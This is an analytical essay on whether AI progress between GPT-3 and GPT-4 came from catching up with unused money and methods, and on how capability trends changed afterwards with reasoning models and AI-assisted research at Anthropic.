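Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. Many of the small runs should have ended before that point, so they needed extra text just to finish warming up. Models of all sizes also used the same batch size, the amount of text a model reads between adjustments of its parameters. At half a million tokens, it was so large that the best small models made only a few hundred adjustments in all.

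All three mistakes distorted the results for small models, but the distortion shrank as models grew, so the best model size seemed to rise steeply with compute. The learning-rate schedule, which DeepMind had suspected was the cause, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, ran the test in the opposite direction. They simulated DeepMind's study at a small scale with Kaplan's way of counting parameters, and got exponents close to Kaplan's.

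This took little compute to discover. The largest compute budget that Porian and colleagues used was about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/12,000 of GPT-3's. Even if all of their roughly 900 runs had used that much, the total would have been about 7% of the compute used to train GPT-3. But they knew the right answer before they started, and they used training settings that other groups had worked out after 2020.

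Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, says the correction took so long because it saved little until training runs became huge and because finding it required training many massive models. The experiments of 2024 weaken the second reason. The first is partly right, since the saving at GPT-2's scale was less than twofold, but GPT-3 was already large enough for the saving to matter.

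### What did not exist yet

Nobody could have found some methods before a model like GPT-3 existed. Chain-of-thought prompting requires no extra training or new technology, so a user could in principle have tried it in 2020. But the original GPT-3 could barely reason in steps, and a researcher who tried the prompt would probably have concluded that it didn't work. The method needed large models with better training, which arrived in 2022.

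Instruction tuning at scale falls between the two cases. It combined labelled datasets, written instructions, and further training of an existing model, all of which were old. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI lacked only the expectation that instruction tuning GPT-3 would carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Much of the data was also available, since GitHub already held a lot of code that GPT-3 never had as a dedicated source.

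FlashAttention required a new idea but no new hardware. Byrnes notes that the original version made some training setups three times as fast, though others gained less. FlashAttention appeared around when GPT-4's training run began, so it is unlikely to explain much of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.

Nvidia announced the A100, the chip OpenAI used for GPT-4, in the same month that OpenAI published GPT-3. Cottier and colleagues date the next chip, the H100, to September 2022, a month after OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

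The gains from scale-dependent methods grow with compute, so a researcher in 2020 who tested a method on a small model and saw no gain could not tell whether it would help a model a thousand times larger. The Transformer's lead over recurrent networks, for example, grows with compute. Hestness and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that a better architecture lowers the error curve without making it steeper, which would make a method's advantage the same at every size and small experiments enough to rank methods. But they had compared recurrent networks only with one another.

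### Do methods stay close to their ceiling?

Byrnes thinks the record of language models supports the view that people who try to do something in machine learning soon come close to the best that the available data and hardware allow, a view Byrnes loosely associates with Christiano. On the rival view, large efficiency gains always remain, and finding them takes thousands of years of researchers' time. If the first view is right, methods in 2020 would already have been near their limit, with few existing ideas left to put to use, and money would have been the main unused resource.

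Byrnes guesses that optimising for particular hardware can make a crude early program 20 times as fast, and a program that engineers have already improved for months perhaps 3 times as fast. These gains are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. OpenAI's chips were about 19% busy during GPT-3's training, so better use of the same chips could have brought at most about a fivefold gain.

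The estimates of what changed after GPT-3 let us test the claim. The low estimate for model design and balance was a factor of about 8, and its parts divide on a logarithmic scale like this:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share | Status in May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better balance of size and data | 3 | 53% | unknown, but cheap to find |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | 34% | known, but immature |
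| Smaller changes to the network | 1.3 | 13% | partly new |

The high estimate divides in nearly the same way, with 46% for balance, 36% for the mixture of experts and 18% for the rest. So only about a third of this gain came from an idea that was already published, and about half came from correcting a mistake. Together, those two were worth a factor of about 6 on the low estimate. That is small compared with the 22,000-fold improvement that the halving time of Ho and colleagues implies, as Byrnes would expect, but substantial compared with a 67-fold increase in compute.

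The mistake counts against a strict version of the claim, because for two years the best-funded laboratories trained their largest models with roughly three times the compute they needed. Byrnes treats this as the one exception, but one is a lot in so short a history. The claim also excludes RLHF and better data, which Byrnes puts in other categories, and those were the clearest examples of unused opportunities. Byrnes calls it "a big if" whether the analysis is right and doesn't think such analogies are strong evidence.

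The catch-up explanation is about half right for methods. RLHF, instruction tuning, training on code and a better balance between model size and training data were all within OpenAI's reach when it trained GPT-3, or soon after. Chain-of-thought prompting, workable mixtures of experts and much of the filtering of web text came from later research, some of which required experiments on GPT-3. New ideas kept appearing throughout the period, and nothing suggests that researchers were working through a fixed list.

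### What the runs cost beside what companies spent

The money is easier to measure. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $27.6 billion on research and development in 2020. Microsoft spent about $19 billion in its financial year to June 2020, and Facebook about $18 billion in 2020. Alphabet's rate comes to $3.15 million an hour, day and night, which gives a sense of scale for OpenAI's costs:

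| Cost | Amount | Alphabet's research spending in 2020 for the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, final run | $1.8 million | 34 minutes |
| GPT-4, final run | $40 million | 13 hours |
| GPT-4, hardware for the whole project | $90 million | 29 hours |
| GPT-4's cluster, bought new | $800 million | 11 days |

The first three amounts are amortised costs and exclude staff costs, which add a good deal. Cottier and colleagues found that hardware made up 47% to 64% of the development cost of the four models they studied. That share would put GPT-4's total at roughly $140 million to $190 million, or at most about two and a half days of Alphabet's research spending.

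In its results for 2020, Alphabet (2021) announced that it would assume its servers last four years instead of three, and some network equipment five instead of three. The slower depreciation would improve its 2021 operating result by about $2.1 billion. That is more than 50 times the cost of GPT-4's final training run, which is mostly the same kind of depreciation.

GPT-4's costs are those of 2022, however, and computation was dearer in 2020. On the V100 chips that trained GPT-3, at the same 19% utilisation, a run of GPT-4's size would have needed

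2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (24 trillion × 3,600) ≈ 240 million chip-hours

To finish in 95 days, OpenAI would have needed about 107,000 chips, more than ten times as many as it used for GPT-3. The chips, servers and network would have cost about $2.5 billion new and lost about $120 million in value during the run. OpenAI could not have afforded to buy them, but the price was about 11% of the $22 billion that Alphabet invested in buildings and equipment in 2020, and Google also had its own AI chips. However, no one had ever trained a single model on a cluster that size, so even a company with enough money would have lacked the experience.

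### The case that the money was idle

Gwern's essay on what GPT-3 implied, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, made the most forceful argument at the time. It put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million and noted that the model had used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained to play Go in 2017. A company had therefore already been willing to spend on that scale, though not on language. Gwern expected models with trillions of parameters to cost between $10 million and $100 million, a range that includes the later cost of GPT-4's final training run.

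On this account, the large companies lacked belief in scaling. DeepMind thought that general intelligence would need many separate inventions, each copied from a function of the brain, and Google's other AI group preferred work that would soon be useful in products. OpenAI believed that simple networks would keep improving as they grew. It had no rich parent company, so it had to set up a company that could take investors' money. Gwern predicted that OpenAI's rivals would be slow to follow. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Gwern noted that no one besides OpenAI had trained a dense language model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was a tenth of GPT-3's size.

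Karpathy remembered GPT-3 in much the same way in 2024. Around 2011, he wrote, researchers mainly lacked good algorithms, and he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times as large. The GPT-3 paper changed that by describing a model that got better at many practical tasks simply by being made larger. From then on, he thought, better algorithms were "a bonus, not a necessity", though he added that this might not last. This is one researcher's recollection, and he did not say how large the bonus was. It does suggest that people in the field saw more uses for compute in 2020 than they had compute for.

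Christiano argued in early 2023 that ChatGPT made such an impression because the public had badly underestimated what language models could do. He thought people would have realized this eventually, probably with GPT-4 if not before. More generally, he worried that holding back spending or useful products leads to faster change later, when people find out what was possible all along.

His argument concerns the money that came after ChatGPT. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so none of that money could have paid for the training run. In May 2022, Gwern predicted that the giant companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to offer powerful models directly to the public. Gwern later called this the most important mistake in the forecast, because ChatGPT frightened the companies into doing so.

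### The case that it was not

Money is idle only if its owners have good reason to think that spending it would work. Before GPT-3, the scaling studies of 2017 and 2020 gave them some reason, but even sympathetic observers had doubts. Gwern had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, and thought the returns to size were starting to shrink because other large models had disappointing results. GPT-3, which cost a few million dollars, settled the question, and only then did the opportunity become clear to those with billions to spend.

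Forecasts at the time predicted a model's loss but not its abilities. Gwern took OpenAI's fitted formula for loss, 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is compute in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and extended it to a hypothetical GPT-4. For the 67-fold increase in compute that OpenAI apparently made, the formula gives a loss 18% lower than GPT-3's. Gwern did not know what new abilities such a fall would bring, and knew of nobody else who did. In an online debate in 2021, one forecaster judged from earlier trends in perplexity that GPT-3 had come only a year or two early. The other side replied that people would pay for abilities, and nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. An executive deciding in 2020 whether to buy a $2.5 billion cluster could have estimated how far the loss would fall, but not what the resulting model could be used for.

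Training runs also grew more slowly than the idea of a sudden release suggests. Soon after GPT-3 came out, one widely read post warned that Google, Facebook and others might start projects 100 times larger within months. Google's PaLM, almost two years later, used eight times GPT-3's compute, and even GPT-4 only kept up with the field's long-term trend in compute. One later version of the overhang argument allows for this delay. In that version, GPT-3 had already reached the limit of what an ordinary industrial research group could spend without special permission, and anything much larger needed a decision at the top of a company.

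Steady growth in training costs can still be a catch-up with money that was already available, if the costs grow faster than the budgets that pay for them. Alphabet's research spending grew by about 6% in 2020, while Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year. Costs can only grow that much faster than budgets by taking a larger share of them, and the share was tiny at the start. OpenAI's cost per run rose from $1.8 million to about $40 million, equivalent to a rise from 0.007% to 0.15% of Alphabet's research spending.

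Companies could therefore have paid for GPT-4-sized runs well before they saw a good reason to, and spending was catching up with what they could already afford. Even with GPT-4, it remained far below that limit. If the cost of a single run kept growing 2.4-fold a year from $40 million, it would take another seven or eight years to match Alphabet's entire research budget for 2020.

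## Whether progress slowed after 2023, as a catch-up would predict

If OpenAI and its rivals were using up previously unused money and methods between 2020 and 2023, AI should have improved more slowly afterwards. On the index that covers those months best, public models did improve slowly for about 15 months after GPT-4. Then, in September 2024, OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length, and progress became fast again. A single catch-up that ended in 2023 can't explain this return to fast progress, but developers may have found new unused opportunities just as the old ones were running out.

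### How large a slowdown to expect

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. With the compute needed for a given level of performance halving every 8.4 months, the efficiency of methods grew about 2.7-fold a year, so effective compute grew about 12-fold a year.

Suppose companies had reached the limit of their budgets in 2023. Spending on training could then have grown only as fast as the budgets, say by 6% a year, the rate for Alphabet's research spending in 2020. Chips would still have become cheaper, by a factor of about 1.35 a year according to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). If known methods had run out instead, efficiency would have stopped growing. The yearly growth factors would then be:

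| What ran out in 2023 | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Pace against 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 2.7 | 12 | 100% |
| Money | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 54% |
| Methods | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 60% |
| Both | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 14% |

The last column compares logarithms, like the earlier splits between compute and methods. These are the extreme cases, because new ideas never stop entirely.

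The record after 2023 can show whether progress fell to roughly these rates and stayed there. But no record could contradict the claim that every new source of progress had been an unused opportunity all along.

We also can't yet use progress after 2023 to test the claim about money, because companies could still raise their spending in 2025 and so had no reason to slow down in 2023. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The hardware for the whole GPT-4 project had cost about $90 million. The later figures cover all of OpenAI's research, not just one model, but $9 billion is still a third of what Alphabet spent on all research in 2020.

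### Training compute after GPT-4

OpenAI and its rivals had more money, but for two years they didn't use it to train much larger models. Epoch AI found that most of the best models of the 2.5 years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. The very largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but the resulting models were not clearly better than their competitors.

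One exception was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Estimates of its compute vary widely. Redwood Research thought it was perhaps the only model with clearly ten times GPT-4's effective compute, while the figure that Mertens and colleagues used implies 190 times GPT-4's raw compute. GPT-4.5 was better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, but OpenAI soon made plans to withdraw it. Grok 3, a very large model from xAI, seemed little better than models trained with much less compute.

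Six months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding, and probably took less compute to train. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. According to Epoch AI, it did so because extra compute improved models more in post-training than in pre-training, and because it was under too much pressure from competitors to repeat the necessary experiments on a model as large as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 may still have taken more compute than GPT-4.5 in total, if the compute used for experiments is included.

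Press reports blamed the pause in pre-training on a shortage of good text. Redwood Research points out that the public evidence fits equally well with the simpler explanation that more pre-training on reasonably good text no longer helps much. If so, the gains from pre-training did largely run out around 2023, but not for lack of money or methods.

### What reasoning training added

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, but mostly on math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, so people don't have to judge each reply. OpenAI's first reasoning models were o1-preview and o1-mini.

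Ho and Berg (2025) estimated for Epoch AI the compute-equivalent gain from this training, meaning how many times as much pre-training compute would improve scores by the same amount. They fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's ordinary models to their scores on a test, and used it to compare o1 with GPT-4o, the ordinary model on which OpenAI probably built it. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the gain was about 9. Estimates from other tests and other pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude, ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

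This gain comes partly from training and partly from the longer answers that reasoning models write. One version of Claude could answer with or without its long chain of thought, and comparing the two modes suggests that training and longer thinking contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 3 each. The longer answers are expensive, because that version wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it reasoned at length. The estimate also ignores improvements in pre-training over the same months, which could make it too low. The gain was close to zero on about a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI tracks, and small on a fiction-writing test and on one that asks where a photograph was taken.

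Developers had barely begun to spend money on reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1 million for the reinforcement learning of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and by one estimate such spending could grow tenfold every four months.

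That is a second overhang like the first. Companies already had the chips, and moving a small part of them to a new use brought large gains. The gains from o1 to o3 are also hard to classify, because reasoning training was a new method in 2024, but much of the improvement after that came from more compute.

### Capabilities since GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, scores models by the benchmark-combining method of Ho and colleagues. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's data of September 2026 track the best reasoning models and the best other models separately. These are some of the models that set a new record within their own group:

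| Model | Released | Reasoning model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | no | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | no | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | yes | 136.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | yes | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | yes | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | yes | 162.5 |

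The best score rose by less than 4 points in the 15 months after GPT-4. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113.0, about 13 points below GPT-4, and OpenAI took roughly a year to go from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, a little under half that rate. This is close to the slowdown in the table of predictions for the case where either money or methods had run out. We would also expect about this much slowing from the compute record alone. If efficiency kept growing 2.7-fold a year and the compute of the best models only 1.55-fold, progress would have fallen to 57% of its earlier pace.

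However, two or three noisy scores are a weak basis for concluding that progress slowed. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and OpenAI's June 2023 version of the same model scored only 121.9. If GPT-4's original score is a few points too high, the jump to GPT-4 was smaller and the pause after it mostly disappears. In an earlier analysis going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found growth of about 8 points a year up to April 2024, but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. A rate of 6 points a year is only a modest decline from that. The index has no score for GPT-3.

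The later acceleration is much clearer. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. Their fitted line also starts nearly 5 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. To check that the change was real, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later models. For three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep.

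Epoch AI's earlier analysis instead dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1. This is probably because it used a curve with a single bend, which tends to bend before a sudden jump in the data because it has to start climbing early to reach the higher level. But some of the speed-up may have begun with the ordinary models of spring 2024.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and o3's was nearly two hours, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re.

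From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. For models since 2023, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months. Some of the apparent speed-up depends on the choice of tasks, since the older task set gave 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepens the trend.

Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability scores into time horizons, and it gives GPT-4 a horizon of just under four minutes. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so the horizon doubled about seven times in the 49 months between the two models, or about once every seven months. By this rough estimate, the horizon grew faster after GPT-4 than before it. There are too few models from 2020 to 2023 to tell whether growth was unusually fast in those years, as a catch-up would also predict.

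METR's original tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they became less useful as models improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential growth continued on some of them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

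### The pace at Anthropic

The most recent evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period includes the first year of reasoning models, so the new speed-up is in addition to theirs.

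The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone would also fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that its unreleased models make this hard to believe. Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative.

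METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. This makes the slowdown test harder to apply to 2026, because if AI does a growing share of the research, progress could continue at the same speed or faster even as good ideas become scarcer. METR reported no strong diminishing returns, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

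### One catch-up or two

On one reading, the catch-up explanation is wrong. It mainly predicted that progress would slow once companies had used up what was available in 2020, but by 2026 progress was faster than before GPT-4. The 15-month pause is visible in only a few uncertain scores and could be chance. On this view, ideas and money arrive steadily, and GPT-4 looked like the end of a period of fast progress only because it was so far ahead of its competitors at release.

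The other interpretation is that the catch-up was real, but a second one hid the slowdown when it ended. Models without reasoning training improved more slowly after GPT-4, the largest pre-training runs were disappointing, and progress sped up only with the models that used reinforcement learning. Reasoning training also used little compute at first and then grew very quickly, as we would expect if it had been a neglected use of existing chips.

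The second reading explains more of the detail, including why the gains are concentrated in mathematics and programming. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, also supports it. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained them for, and progress on WeirdML didn't accelerate. But it didn't slow either, and the data include only about a year of models from before o1.

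On the second reading, the gains came mainly from idle chips, so progress should have begun to slow between late 2025 and late 2026. In May 2025 Redwood Research guessed that o3's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pre-training, and that companies had enough chips for about 30 times more. At a tenfold increase every four months, they would have reached that limit in six months. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated, more cautiously, that the current growth could continue for little more than a year.

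Progress had not slowed by June 2026. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the ECI rose by about 15 points a year, slightly faster than the trend. No model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5 in the following two months, but a gap that short is normal. The continued pace counts against a second catch-up driven only by compute. However, companies kept building data centres, which added to the room for catch-up, and AI had begun to speed up their research.

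Reasoning training was an unused opportunity only if it would have worked earlier. OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning on language models in 2019, and many problems with checkable answers existed. But Epoch AI thinks that both RLHF and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 and became valuable only at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If so, spending on scale created an opportunity that didn't exist in 2020.

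An experiment could settle this by applying a modern reasoning recipe to base models of different sizes trained with the methods and data of 2020. Large gains on a model like GPT-3 would mean that this improvement had been available but unused for years. The closest published evidence comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 reasoning model trained with about as much compute as GPT-3. It scored 136.8 on the ECI, ten points more than GPT-4. So the compute used in 2020 was enough to train a model that outscored GPT-4, but gpt-oss-20b also benefited from five years of other improvements.
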